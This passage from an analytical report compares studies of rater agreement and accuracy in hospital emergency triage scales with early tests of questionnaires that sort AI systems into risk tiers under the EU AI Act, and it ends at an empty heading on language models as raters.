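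Agreement was lower still in Ghana. Gyedu, Agbedinu and colleagues (2016), in *Triage capabilities of medical trainees in Ghana*, asked 59 senior medical students and 43 junior doctors with no specific training in triage to rate 25 written cases on the four-level South African Triage Scale. Their unweighted kappas were 0.28 and 0.29, their linear kappas were both 0.45 and their quadratic kappas were about 0.60. The quadratic kappas alone would make both groups' performance look tolerably good.

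*Assessment of inter-observer reliability of two five-level triage and acuity scales* (2004), a randomised trial, is at the other end of the range. Ten trained nurses rated the same 200 cases, five using the ESI and five using the Canadian scale. The quadratic kappas were 0.89 and 0.91. Yarnold (2014), in *How to Assess Inter-Observer Reliability of Ratings Made on Ordinal Scales*, reanalysed the ratings with a different statistic and found only moderate reliability. Yarnold was promoting that statistic, so the result calls for caution, but this is another case where the same ratings looked much less reliable under a different measure.

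Most of the spread between 0.3 and 0.9 could therefore come from the choice of measure, the training of the raters and the mix of cases. No single figure represents the reliability of triage. Unweighted results for people new to a scale tend to fall between about 0.3 and 0.5, while weighted results for trained nurses are often above 0.7. Someone using an AI risk questionnaire for the first time is more like the people new to a scale.

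### Easy extremes and difficult boundaries

The Swedish nurses agreed on 85% of ratings for the most urgent cases and 65% for the least urgent, but on only 32% to 40% for the three levels in between. Higher agreement at the ends is expected, partly because some cases, such as cardiac arrest, are obviously urgent, and partly because a rater can misplace a level 1 patient in only one direction but a level 3 patient in two. The second effect appears in the example of 100 invented patients, where the nurses agreed on 15 of the 20 patients that either one had placed at each end level, but on only ten at each middle level.

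Other studies do not all show the same pattern. The percentages below are rounded, and the Swiss row shows matches with the handbook's answers.

| Raters and scale | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 423 Swedish nurses, Canadian scale (Farrohknia and colleagues) | 85% | 40% | 35% | 32% | 65% |
| 20 Canadian nurses, doctors and ambulance staff, Canadian scale (Farrohknia and colleagues) | 78% | 49% | 37% | 41% | 49% |
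| 31 Australian nurses, Australian scale (Farrohknia and colleagues) | 60% | 58% | 79% | 55% | 39% |
| Saudi nurses, Canadian scale (Mirhaghi) | 52% | 56% | 61% | 54% | 56% |
| 69 Swiss nurses, ESI (Jordi and colleagues) | 43% | 48% | 73% | 70% | 63% |

The first two rows fit the pattern, the Saudi figures vary little between levels, and the Australian and Swiss nurses did best on the middle levels. A case at the end of the scale could still be hard, since only one of the 69 nurses correctly placed the lung patient, one of the Swiss level 1 cases.

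It is safer to conclude that raters agree on textbook examples of a tier and disagree on cases near a boundary. The extreme tiers often contain more textbook examples, but this depends on who wrote the cases. A test of an AI questionnaire could likewise produce almost any level of agreement, depending on which cases it used. Raters would have little trouble classifying a spam filter or a system that decides who gets asylum, but much more with a recruitment tool that suggests two extra qualifications. Companies most need an answer for borderline systems like that tool.

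### The same rater twice

Two raters could disagree because they interpret the rules differently, or because the case is so borderline that either of them might have classified it differently on another day. Researchers separate these explanations by asking the same raters to classify the same cases again later.

Fernandes, Wuerz and colleagues (1999), in *How reliable is emergency department triage?*, had 12 nurses assess five scripted patients in person, twice over six weeks. Agreement between the nurses' first and second ratings was 0.76, but only four of the 12 gave all five patients the same level both times. These results are compatible because if a nurse has an 80% chance of repeating each rating, the chance of repeating all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

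In *Reliability of the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale*, Fernandes, McLeod and colleagues had 78 nurses rate ten written cases and found a kappa of 0.70 between nurses. When 33 of them rated the cases again 90 days later, the kappa between their old and new ratings was 0.74, only slightly higher than between nurses. The trainees in Ghana repeated 74% to 77% of their ratings exactly after only a week.

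If nurses agree with their own earlier ratings only slightly more than with their colleagues' ratings, differences between nurses explain only a small part of the disagreement. Much of it must come from the cases, the wording of the scale or inconsistency, and replacing the raters would not fix that. The estimate is rough because fewer than half of the 78 nurses returned for the second rating, and some may have remembered their first answers.

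De Souza, Chianca and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability analysis of the Manchester Triage System*, measured reliability at each step of the triage decision. The nurse chooses a flowchart for the patient's complaint, then a "discriminator", the sign or symptom that decides the urgency, and arrives at a level. The researchers compared the answers of 361 Brazilian nurses on 28 written cases with reference answers. Kappa was 0.72 for the flowchart, 0.55 for the discriminator and 0.69 for the level. When 153 of the nurses repeated the test, their agreement with their own first answers was 0.57 for the discriminator and 0.70 for the level.

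So nurses often reached the right level for a different reason. Two raters using an AI questionnaire could likewise give quite different answers and still assign the same tier. A study that compared only the tiers would miss this, and the raters might assign different tiers to the next system. Comparing their answers question by question would also show which questions need rewriting.

### Written cases and live patients

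Most of these studies used written cases, which are cheap and give every rater the same information. But written cases leave out much of what a nurse would see in person, so a rater knows that a patient is pale or struggling to breathe only if the writer mentions it.

*Triage Tool Inter-rater Reliability* (Worster, Sardo and colleagues, 2007) directly compared agreement on live patients with agreement on written cases. Agreement was 0.9 for live patients and 0.76 for written cases, according to *Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?* (Ebrahimi, Mirhaghi and colleagues, 2020). But when Ebrahimi and colleagues pooled studies of children's triage, they found no advantage for live patients, with weighted kappas of 0.71 for live patients and 0.74 for written cases, a difference well within the margin of error. Agreement was also high for a Scandinavian children's scale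 in *A reliability study of the rapid emergency triage and treatment system*, at 0.82 and 0.84 on written cases and 0.76 on 200 live patients, although the researchers used different statistics for the two designs.

Raters in live studies may not be fully independent. In *Performance of a three-level triage scale in live triage encounters*, Lam, Kwok and colleagues (2020) had a duty nurse assess 151 patients in Hong Kong while a second nurse watched in silence. The nurses recorded their levels separately and agreed on 146 patients, for a kappa of 0.81. But the second nurse heard the answers to the first nurse's questions, so the study did not test how well they would have agreed if each had conducted the interview alone. The patients were also easy to classify, since none belonged in the most urgent level and about 85% belonged in the least urgent.

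An equivalent test for AI would give two reviewers the same file on a system. That would measure whether they interpret the file the same way, but not whether they would have asked the developer the same questions, which might be where much of the disagreement starts in practice. A fuller test would have each reviewer gather the facts independently, but it would cost far more.

### What training and clearer descriptors change

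Training seems to help, although few studies isolate its effect. Gyedu and colleagues contrast the untrained doctors in their study with nurses at a hospital in Pakistan who had had one hour of training in the same South African scale. The nurses' agreement was moderate to substantial, and they repeated 87% of their own ratings. But they had also used the scale at work for at least a month before the test, so the training may explain only part of these results.

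Experts also agreed more often than nurses in an Iranian study of the ESI, but the size of the difference again depends on the measure. Mirhaghi et al. (2015), in *Emergency Severity index*, reported kappas of 0.54 for nurses, 0.45 for doctors and 0.81 for experts. The gap in raw agreement was much smaller, with nurses agreeing on 79% of cases and experts on 85%. If these are ordinary unweighted kappas, they imply chance agreement of about 54% for the nurses and 21% for the experts. The experts must then have spread their ratings more evenly across the levels, and that alone would have raised their kappa.

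Changing the rules can reduce agreement. Fernandes, McLeod and colleagues had nurses rate ten cases, five of which should have moved to a different level under a 2008 revision of the Canadian scale. Kappa was 0.73 for the five unaffected cases and 0.50 for the other five, even though all the nurses had completed standard training that covered the revision. The researchers could not tell whether the new rules were harder to apply or the nurses had not learned them well enough. Companies that apply the AI Act will face the same difficulty each time the Commission changes its guidelines.

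Training material needs cases with settled answers, which are hard to write. Gerdtz, Collins and colleagues (2008), in *Optimizing triage consistency in Australian emergency departments*, asked 42 nurses to rate 237 written cases for a national training kit. Kappa for the whole set was only 0.41, and the developers kept only the cases that reached 0.6. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *ETEK scenario development and validation methods* (2024) describes the second edition, for which the cases were validated again. Filtering suits a teaching kit, but researchers who used the remaining cases to measure agreement would overstate it, because the cases that cause disagreement would already have been removed.

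The evidence that clearer descriptors improve agreement is mixed. Lam and colleagues think an earlier three-level scale scored only 0.35 partly because it did not describe the patients who belonged in each level, whereas their own scale has an extensive list. But the earlier study also used just five scripted patients, so the descriptors may not account for the whole difference in scores.

In *FRENCH versus ESI* (2022), Aubrion, Clanet and colleagues compared the ESI with a French scale built on 100 specific complaints, signs and measurements. Sixteen experienced nurses matched the reference answers more often with the French scale (60%) than with the ESI (53%), and nursing students showed a similar gap. But the nurses did not agree with one another more closely with the French scale. Their linear kappas were 0.52 with the French scale and 0.58 with the ESI, a difference that could easily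 be chance. The students' kappas were 0.31 and 0.41.

The comparison is flawed because each scale had its own set of 60 cases, and the ESI set contained twice as many from the two most urgent levels. Mirhaghi (2023), in *Informative triage scales may be superior to non-informative ones*, suggests that detailed scales may mainly help people without much expertise, because terms such as "high-risk situation" in the ESI leave experienced nurses room to use their judgement but give beginners little to go on. That would matter for AI questionnaires, since the person filling one in is often a project manager who has never assessed a system.

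## How accurate hospital triage is

Nurses can agree on a triage level and still be wrong, so researchers also check levels against stand-ins for urgency, such as death or admission to intensive care. To measure urgency directly, a hospital would have to make some patients wait on purpose and see who came to harm. Viana, Bragança and colleagues (2023) point out in *Validity of the Paediatric Canadian Triage Acuity Scale in a Tertiary Hospital* that this would be unethical. The choice of stand-in can greatly change how accurate triage appears.

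### Stand-ins for urgency

Zachariasse and colleagues reviewed 66 studies in 2019. To judge how accurate triage was, 47 of the studies used hospital admission, 27 used the length of the visit, 14 used the resources a patient needed, 13 used admission to intensive care, 12 used death in the emergency department and nine used expert opinion. Most studies used more than one of these measures.

Death is a clear outcome, but it is too rare in the emergency department to compare triage scales. On average, about 0.2% of adults and fewer than 0.01% of children in the reviewed studies died there. The result also depends on how long researchers count deaths, because a patient who dies two weeks after admission may not have needed urgent care on arrival. Mirhaghi (2025), in *Comment on van wegen et al*, reanalysed figures from Dutch hospitals and found that nurses using the ESI had put 89% of the patients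 who died in the emergency department in the two most urgent levels, but only 58% of those who died in hospital.

Intensive care admission is a more practical measure, but it misses people who need treatment within minutes and then go home, such as those with a severe allergic reaction. Severe illness is also not always urgent. Viana and colleagues give the example of a stable cancer patient, who may need a hospital bed but can safely wait for it. Kuriyama, Ikegami and Nakayama add in *Impact of age on the discriminative ability of an emergency triage system* that very old patients and their doctors may choose less invasive treatment, so some critically ill people never reach intensive care.

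Ordinary hospital admission depends even more on local practices. In the Portuguese hospital that Viana and colleagues studied, children in level 5 were admitted slightly more often than children in level 4 (1.7% against 1.2%), because patients had to come in through the emergency department when the admissions office was closed.

Counting the resources a patient uses matches how nurses choose between ESI levels 3, 4 and 5, but researchers define resources differently, and the count is a poor measure of how much danger the patient is in.

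Expert review can take in details that a simple count leaves out. In a Brazilian study, *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, the treating physician assigned a second ESI level at the end of each visit, knowing which resources the patient had used and what had happened. The researchers treated the physician's level as correct. This standard relies on hindsight, so a nurse could make a sensible decision with the facts available on arrival and still be marked wrong.

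Viana and colleagues show how much the stand-in matters. They compared the same triage decisions, from 452,798 children's visits, with several outcomes:

| Stand-in | Share of visits | Sensitivity of levels 1 and 2 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0.1% | 89% | 0.96 |
| Intermediate care | 1.5% | 16% | 0.71 |
| Any hospital admission | 4.7% | 31% | 0.76 |
| Any medication, laboratory test or scan | 55.3% | 9% | 0.59 |

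The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen child with the outcome had a more urgent level than a randomly chosen child without it, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. By this measure, the same decisions look excellent in the first row and poor in the last.

Some of the difference is arithmetic. Nurses put about 6% of the children in levels 1 and 2, while 55% needed a medication or test. Even if every child in those two levels had needed one, the sensitivity could not have exceeded 11%. Needing a medication or test is too common to be a fair measure of how accurately nurses assign levels meant for few patients.

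Researchers can also combine several stand-ins for urgency. In *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care* (Zachariasse, Seiger and colleagues, 2017), a panel of six specialists combined vital signs, treatment and where the patient went next into three categories of urgency. The researchers compared these categories with nurses' decisions on 288,663 patients in three hospitals. At a university hospital in Rotterdam, nurses gave high priority to 80% of the adults who died in the department or needed intensive care, but to only 47% of the adults in the panel's most urgent category.

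At the Portuguese hospital in that study, the figures were 84% and 87%. The nurses there may have been better at spotting urgent patients, but the hospital also had no data on emergency surgery or on admission to high care, a step below intensive care. Its most urgent category therefore left out some patients whom the Dutch hospitals would have included.

### When the triage level changes the outcome

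A triage level affects how soon a patient gets treatment, which affects the outcomes researchers use to judge the level. Suppose 100 patients arrive with equally dangerous infections and all belong in level 2. Nurses put 80 in level 2 and 20 in level 3, so the true sensitivity is 80%. Doctors treat the level 2 patients promptly, and 25% of them end up in intensive care, compared with 50% of the level 3 patients, who have to wait. A researcher who counts intensive care admissions would find 20 from level 2 and 10 from level 3, and would underestimate the sensitivity at 67% because prompt treatment kept some correctly classified patients out of intensive care.

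The bias can also go the other way. Viana and colleagues note that doctors may consider the triage level when deciding whether to order tests or admit someone. If the nurses made the same decisions as in the previous example, but doctors admitted 60% of the level 2 patients and only 30% of the equally ill level 3 patients, a researcher who counted admissions would find 48 at level 2 and 6 at level 3, for a sensitivity of 89%.

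Even the data researchers collect can depend on the nurse's first impression. In the 2017 Manchester study, nurses decided whose vital signs to measure. Heart rates were available for 74% of patients in the panel's most urgent category but only 36% in the least urgent, and Zachariasse and colleagues treated missing readings as normal. This was probably right for most patients, but if a nurse wrongly thought someone was well and did not take their pulse, the study had no heart rate that could reveal the mistake.

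Patients also get better or worse during a visit, so *Manchester triage system in paediatric emergency care* warns that information from the end of the visit may be a poor guide to how urgent a child was on arrival. A randomised trial could at least show whether one triage method leads to better outcomes than another, but in 2019 Zachariasse and colleagues knew of no controlled trial of triage's effect on patients.

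### Five million visits in California

Sax and colleagues tried to create a more complete stand-in from electronic health records. They studied 5,315,176 adult visits between 2016 and 2020 to 21 Kaiser Permanente Northern California community hospitals, all of which used version 4 of the ESI.

Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses first ranked treatments by how critical they were. The top rank covered lifesaving interventions within an hour of arrival, such as putting a patient on a ventilator. The second covered the same interventions later in the visit, some other urgent drugs, and breathing support without a tube. We will call both ranks critical interventions. The team then combined this ranking with the number of types of resource that each patient used:

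| Level the nurse chose | Too low (undertriage) if the patient | Too high (overtriage) if the patient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not possible | Used fewer than two types of resource and had no critical intervention |
| 2 | Had a lifesaving intervention within an hour | Used fewer than two types of resource |
| 3 | Had any critical intervention | Used fewer than two types of resource |
| 4 | Used two or more types of resource, had any ranked intervention or needed admission | Used no resources |
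| 5 | Used any resource, had any ranked intervention or needed admission | Not possible |

The team checked these rules against more than 400 patient records, correcting the algorithm until it captured over 95% of events accurately and they agreed with over 90% of its results. Pairs of clinicians then reviewed another 200 randomly chosen records without seeing the algorithm's results, and agreement was 96%. Most disagreements involved factors that are hard to extract from a database, such as pain, long consultations and social problems.

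This is a more careful check than most triage studies include. But the reviewers were the same eight people who wrote the definitions, so the 96% mainly shows that the algorithm applied those definitions as they intended. Another group of clinicians might have written different definitions.

By these rules, nurses chose the correct level in 67.8% of visits, too high a level (overtriage) in 28.9% and too low a level (undertriage) in 3.3%. They put 61.4% of patients in level 3. The highest undertriage rate at any hospital was three times the lowest, and the highest overtriage rate was 2.5 times the lowest, even though the hospitals belonged to one organisation and used the same version of the scale. Differences in patients as well as in nurses' practice could explain those gaps.

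The 28.9% overtriage figure mostly means that nurses expected patients to need more tests and treatments than they did. Under the rules in the table, a level 2 patient who has a blood test and an X-ray counts as correctly triaged even if they were never in danger, while a level 3 patient who has only the blood test counts as overtriaged. The mistake is clearer for about a quarter of the overtriaged patients (7% of all visits), who were in level 2 or 3 and used no resources at all.

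The undertriage figure has a similar problem. In 24,181 visits, a level 3 patient counted as undertriaged because they received a drug in the second rank. In half of these visits, the drug was a concentrated sugar solution, which doctors give for dangerously low blood sugar. More than half of the patients who received it were taking insulin or a similar diabetes drug. Some may have arrived with low blood sugar, but others may have developed it while waiting, in which case the nurse could have chosen a reasonable level. Sax and colleagues recorded the time of each treatment, but they acknowledge that this cannot fully account for patients who unexpectedly got worse.

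### Why 3.3% and one third are both right

Sax and colleagues also report that the ESI's sensitivity for critical illness was only 65.9%, meaning that nurses put about a third of critically ill patients in level 3, 4 or 5. That share is much larger than the 3.3% because it is out of the few visits by people who needed a critical intervention, while the 3.3% is out of all visits.

The published figures make it possible to estimate how few. Nurses put 18.12% of patients in levels 1 and 2, and specificity was 83.4%. If x is the share of patients who were critically ill:

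0.659x + 0.166(1 − x) = 0.1812

The first term is the critically ill patients in levels 1 and 2, and the second is everyone else in those levels. Solving the equation gives x = 0.031, or about 31 patients in every 1,000.

| Per 1,000 visits (estimated) | Critically ill | Not critically ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or 2 | 20 | 161 | 181 |
| Level 3, 4 or 5 | 11 | 808 | 819 |
| Total | 31 | 969 | 1,000 |

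The 11 patients in the second row are about a third of the critically ill but only 1.1% of all patients. They are also a third of the 33 patients per 1,000 who were undertriaged overall (3.3%). Most of the other 22 were in level 4 or 5 and needed a hospital bed or more tests than the nurse expected. This estimate fits with Sax and colleagues, who think around two-thirds of undertriage may matter less clinically.

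A hospital could truthfully advertise that its nurses undertriage only 3.3% of patients. Someone having a stroke would care more about the other figure.

### Why other studies report different figures

The meta-analysis by Wandl and colleagues reports better results for the ESI. Its pooled estimates for short-term death were a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 71%. For intensive care admission, both figures were 82%. On either outcome, nurses using the ESI missed just under a fifth of the patients they most needed to identify, compared with a third in California.

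Much of that gap probably comes from the definition of critical illness. The Californian definition includes people who received certain urgent drugs at any point in the visit, many of whom would not have died or gone to intensive care. Among the roughly 28,000 patients who needed a lifesaving intervention within an hour, nurses put only 14% in levels 3 to 5, so sensitivity for this sicker group was about 86%, slightly higher than the pooled estimates. However, they put 47% of these patients in level 2 when they belonged in level 1.

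| Scale and source | Stand-in | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESI, Sax and colleagues | Any critical intervention | 66% | 83% |
| ESI, Sax and colleagues | Lifesaving intervention within an hour | 86% | Not reported |
| ESI, Wandl and colleagues | Short-term death | 82% | 71% |
| ESI, Wandl and colleagues | Intensive care | 82% | 82% |
| Manchester, adults, Zachariasse and colleagues (2017) | Panel's most urgent category | 47% to 87% | 84% to 94% |

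Measured accuracy also depends on the kind of study. Of the 27 studies in the meta-analysis, 24 took place in academic hospitals, 22 covered only one hospital each, and half had fewer than about 1,800 patients. Wandl and colleagues judged that 12 had a high risk of bias in how they selected patients, and they say individual studies tend to be too optimistic. The Californian study, by contrast, covered nearly all adult visits to ordinary hospitals over five years.

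Results also varied so widely between studies that a hospital would learn little from the pooled estimates about how well its own nurses perform. Sensitivity ranged from 46% to 100% for death and from 55% to 100% for intensive care, and specificity for death ranged from 19% to 90%. Some of the lowest results came from studies of special groups, such as older people or patients with cancer, but excluding those studies changed the averages only modestly. The 95% confidence interval for intensive care sensitivity runs from 65% to 91%, which just includes the 66% from California.

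Zachariasse and colleagues did not pool the studies in their 2019 review because the studies differed too much. Sensitivity for intensive care ranged from 58% to 88% in adults and from 71% to 93% in children, with no clear difference between the ESI, the Manchester system and the Canadian scale. Performance varied so much within each scale that a hospital might gain more from improving how it uses its current scale than from switching to another. Direct comparisons do not establish whether one scale is better, because in most of them the same nurse applied both scales to the same patient or the nurses could see each other's answers.

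In *Emergency Severity Index Version 4 and Triage of Pediatric Emergency Department Patients* (2024), Sax and another team applied the same kind of algorithm to 1,016,816 children's visits at the Californian hospitals. Nurses had triaged 34.1% of the visits correctly, overtriaged 58.5% and undertriaged 7.4%.

Most of the errors were therefore on the cautious side. One plausible reason is that many children with minor illnesses go home after only an examination and perhaps some medicine by mouth, neither of which counts as a resource, so a nurse who expected tests would have chosen too urgent a level. But the undertriage rate was more than twice the adult rate, and the researchers described the ESI's sensitivity for critically ill children as poor, according to MDedge, a medical news site. The sensitivities of 71% to 93% in the 2019 review also concern children, but they measure how well nurses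 spot a child who needs intensive care.

### Which patients nurses misjudge more often

Error rates differ between groups of patients. In the Californian adult study, nurses chose the correct level for 71% of White patients and 61% of Black patients. They undertriaged 3.1% of White patients and 4.0% of Black patients, and overtriaged 26% and 35%, respectively. After adjusting for age, other illnesses, vital signs, the hospital and several other factors, Sax and colleagues estimated that Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage and a 4.6% higher risk of overtriage.

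Undertriage was also more common among men, younger adults, people from poorer neighbourhoods and people who arrived outside office hours. The risk was 30% higher for patients taking insulin or a similar diabetes drug, and 37% higher for those who had recently been in intensive care. Hospitals often have this medical history on file, and the researchers suggest flagging it for the triage nurse.

These comparisons have the same weakness as the overall figures, because they depend on what doctors did next. If doctors order fewer tests for Black patients with the same symptoms, those patients will appear overtriaged even when the nurse was right. A 2026 conference abstract, *Using Standardized Cases to Investigate Emergency Department Triage Disparities*, notes that unequal access to healthcare might mean that patients from different groups arrive with different needs, so a difference in triage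 levels does not by itself prove that nurses are biased. Giving nurses written cases that differ only in the patient's race or ethnicity would separate the two explanations, although nurses may treat written cases differently from real patients.

Similar differences appear among children. The 2024 study found more undertriage among Asian, Black and Hispanic children than among White children, and among children who had other illnesses or came by ambulance. *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department* (Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues, 2026) looked at mental and behavioural health visits to 15 US emergency departments. The adjusted odds of undertriage were 46% higher for Hispanic children and 28% higher for Black children than for White children, and 31% higher for children who preferred Spanish than for those who preferred English. The unadjusted undertriage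 rates were nearly equal across groups, so the finding depends heavily on the statistical model.

That study also has an unusual problem with its reference standard. It classed 57% of the visits as overtriage, and nurses had put 83.5% of the children in level 2. The ESI handbook tells nurses to use level 2 for children who are a danger to themselves or others. Yet the researchers counted a level 2 child as overtriaged if the child had normal vital signs, was fully alert, was not in severe pain and received no emergency medication. A suicidal teenager could meet all these conditions, so the standard could miss the danger and count a nurse's correct use of the handbook as overtriage.

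The evidence on older patients seems contradictory. Kuriyama and colleagues studied 27,120 adults in a Japanese hospital and found that triage accuracy fell with age. The area under the curve for intensive care dropped from 0.85 in the youngest group to 0.71 in the oldest. They suggest that older people can have normal vital signs even when seriously ill. In California, however, people aged 80 or over had a 34% lower risk of undertriage and a 30% lower risk of overtriage than people under 30.

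Both studies may be right, because they measured different things. Older patients tend to need several tests, so under the Californian rules a nurse who puts them in level 2 or 3 is usually correct. In the Japanese study, a patient in level 2 counted as overtriaged unless they went to intensive care or died in the department, and some very old patients may have declined intensive care. The Japanese study also excluded patients who came by ambulance, because doctors saw them immediately.

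### What later steps have to catch

Mirhaghi argues that even the best of these results are not good enough. In the Dutch data, nurses using the ESI had assigned less urgent levels to 11% of the patients who died in the emergency department and 40% of those who needed intensive or coronary care. Chest pain is especially hard to judge on arrival because the diagnosis relies on a heart tracing and a blood test, so Mirhaghi recommends having rapid versions of such tests in the triage room.

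Wandl and colleagues respond to such criticism by noting that triage only sets the order in which patients are seen, and that nobody sends a patient home based on a triage level alone. They agree that missing one in five high-risk patients would be "clearly an unacceptable rate" if the ESI were the only safeguard. The doctors and nurses who take over after triage must therefore stay alert with every patient, including those in the low levels. Later checks can also correct the opposite error. For example, a quick heart tracing may show that a level 2 patient can safely wait.

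This defence of the scale is fair, but it holds only if the later steps come soon enough. *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index* notes that level 3 patients often wait hours for definitive care. Nurses in California assigned level 3 to some patients with septic shock who needed a ventilator, and level 4 to some patients having strokes that required clot-dissolving drugs. A doctor would eventually have examined all of them, but their triage level helped determine how long they waited.

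## What tests of AI risk questionnaires have found

Only a handful of studies have tested AI tiering instruments, and they are far smaller than studies of hospital triage, which can draw on millions of visits. In the early tests, from 2021 to 2023, people classified AI systems from short written descriptions, and those applying the EU's rules used drafts of the AI Act. In newer studies, company staff applied the final Act, or language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, did the rating. None of these studies had raters apply Canada's point score or Australia's table.

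### A decision tree for the AI Act

Hanif, Constantino and colleagues at Delft University of Technology turned the draft Act into 20 questions arranged roughly as a decision tree (*Tough Decisions?*, 2023). They asked 16 people, seven with a legal background and nine with a technical one, to sort AI systems into the draft's four classes: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. Each person classified four systems using only their own understanding of the Act, then four others using the tree.

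Four of the eight systems were obvious cases that the draft covered, such as a spam filter and a chatbot. The other four came from published discussions of difficult cases. One of these was a social robot that records the behaviour of children with autism to help with their treatment.

| | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious cases classified correctly | 66% | 72% |
| Agreement on obvious cases (alpha) | 0.32 | 0.44 |
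| Agreement on hard cases (alpha) | 0.23 | 0.09 |

In each round, participants gave 32 answers on obvious cases. They got 21 right without the tree and 23 right with it. One of the two additional correct answers came from the lawyers and the other from the remaining participants. Even if all 32 answers were independent, the true accuracy with the tree could be from about 55% to 84%.

The study's design adds further doubt. The unaided round always came first, so practice may explain some of the gain. The systems also rotated between participants, so two people saw all four obvious cases without the tree and two others saw all four with it. If the second pair knew the Act better, their higher accuracy would be wrongly attributed to the tree. The paper says that the tree considerably improved the accuracy of people without a legal background. *Enhancing AI Systems Classification Framework* (Hanif,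 2023), the master's thesis behind the paper, calls the overall improvement slight, which is closer to what the results support.

The drop in agreement on hard cases is more worrying, because those are the cases people would want a tool for. Among participants without a legal background, alpha fell from 0.16 to −0.03, so with the tree they agreed no more than they would by chance. These figures are also uncertain because there were so few ratings. A plausible explanation for the drop is that a tree replaces one overall judgement with a series of smaller ones, so two people who interpret a single vague term differently can end up on different branches. Hanif blames unclear definitions and a lack of context in the descriptions. Similarly, the French triage scale improved nurses' accuracy but not their agreement.

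Hanif and colleagues scored accuracy only on the obvious cases, because some of the hard cases have no settled answer. In the literature, the social robot is classed as either high-risk or limited-risk, and an automatic transcription system as either high-risk or minimal-risk. It is therefore unknown whether the tree made people more accurate on the hard cases.

Classifying a system took about a minute and a half on average, with or without the tree. All eight participants who already knew the Act were slower with the tree, while seven of the eight who did not know the Act were faster. The tree may have saved the newcomers some effort, but they had also had a round of practice before using it.

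### Labels and summary tables

*Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021) tested the frameworks that CSET, the Georgetown research centre, had helped to develop. This earlier experiment had many more raters, 361 Americans from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each rater spent about 11 minutes classifying roughly five systems from short descriptions, which produced 1,831 classifications in total.

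Participants rated characteristics such as a system's impact and its autonomy (how much it does without human involvement), but did not choose an overall risk tier. A regulator could then use these ratings to set a tier. On average, 51% of a participant's ratings matched those of experts.

The results varied with the framework. In the best of the three simple ones, people rated a system's impact as high, medium or low and its autonomy as "action", "decision" or "perception". A system with action autonomy acts by itself, while one with perception autonomy only flags information for a person to evaluate. People matched the experts on 73% of impact ratings and 48% of autonomy ratings. The autonomy ratings were not much better than random guesses, which would match 33% of the time.

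Summary tables and descriptive labels both seemed to help. People who had a table summarising the levels classified more systems consistently and accurately than people who used the same framework without one. The evidence for descriptive labels is weaker. A framework that called the levels of autonomy "significant", "some" and "minimal" had similar average accuracy. Another framework with vaguer labels did clearly worse, but it also had longer definitions and an extra level, and was tested on a different set of systems, so the labels may not be the reason.

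Aiken's raters found it much easier to judge what a system could do to people than its autonomy, meaning how much of the decision it made. A similar judgement matters under the EU's rules, where a listed system's eligibility for the Article 6(3) exemption often depends on how far it influences a human decision.

Some of the raters' errors were overcautious. One description was of a tool that scores the quality of face photographs, which developers of facial recognition use to judge how reliable an image is. Experts thought it posed little risk to individual rights, but 64% of raters said it posed a risk to fundamental rights. Aiken suggests that public debate about facial recognition may have influenced them. Raters were also reluctant to describe any AI system as performing a non-critical activity. If people filling in a questionnaire react to a technology's reputation, they will overestimate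 the risk of harmless systems that use controversial technology, and perhaps underestimate the risk of harmful ones that sound dull.

Eleven US government staff matched the experts on 58% of ratings, compared with 52% for the online workers, but 11 people are too few to establish a difference. Online workers who said they were familiar with AI did no better than the other online workers. Many raters also had trouble with systems that were meant to contain no AI, such as a list of goods subject to export controls.

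### Where specialists and company staff get stuck

AI professionals also struggle to apply the EU's risk classes. In 2023, appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in industry, classified 106 systems from ordinary company departments against drafts of the Act. appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* rated 19 high-risk and 44 low-risk, and found one that might be prohibited. The team could not clearly classify the other 42, or 40%.

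The share of high-risk systems could therefore have been from 18% to 58%, while the European Commission had expected 5% to 15%. The share of unclear cases varied by business function. Nine of the ten systems for human resources were high-risk and 13 of the 14 for marketing and sales were low-risk, but seven of the ten for accounting and finance were unclear.

One unclear case was a system that uses cameras on bridges to spot damage on passing trains. The cameras are not part of the train or the railway, yet a train could have an accident if the system misses the damage. The team could not tell whether the system was a "safety component", which would make it high-risk.

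The 40% figure is the share of systems whose risk class one team found unclear, not a measure of how often independent raters disagree. The team admits that thin descriptions caused some of the doubt. appliedAI also wanted simpler rules for companies, and lawmakers have since rewritten parts of the draft. The study is therefore better evidence of which terms cause confusion than of how many systems are unclear today.

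appliedAI expected companies to classify unclear cases as high-risk to be safe, but in its discussions with EU institutions, most of these cases looked as if they could be low-risk. If both impressions were right, the same system could be put in different tiers depending on who classified it.

Some of the same terms still caused trouble after the Act became law. For *Self-Service or Not?* (2025), Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner built a web tool that asks questions based on the final Act. They gave it to 78 employees of a global company with more than 100,000 staff. Eleven used it while the researchers watched, and 67 used it alone. The employees classified AI systems from their own work, so they knew far more about the systems than a short description would have told them.

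Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 had difficulty with particular questions, and nine of those 21 named the question about other EU product laws. To answer it, they had to know whether any of 20 laws covered their product and, if so, whether that law required an independent check before sale. Few engineers or project managers would know this without asking a lawyer.

The observed sessions revealed mistakes that people may not notice they are making. When the tool asked about prohibited practices, several participants thought about how somebody might misuse their system instead of what it was for, and often misclassified it as a result. An engineer who knows the EU's machinery law well could also confidently apply the wrong definition of "safety component", because that law defines the term differently from the AI Act.

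Definitions and worked examples were the most popular forms of help. Only 9% of the people working alone clicked to get an expert's contact details, although the group rated access to an expert as the most helpful feature. Five of the ten observed participants who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool without help.

Schnitzer and colleagues conclude that these forms of support improved confidence and made classifications more consistent, but their data cannot show the improvement in consistency. The study had no answer key or comparison group, and people classified different systems, so it is impossible to calculate accuracy or agreement. The 46 people who did not report a difficulty may have found the questions easy or got some wrong without realising.

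### Language models as raters

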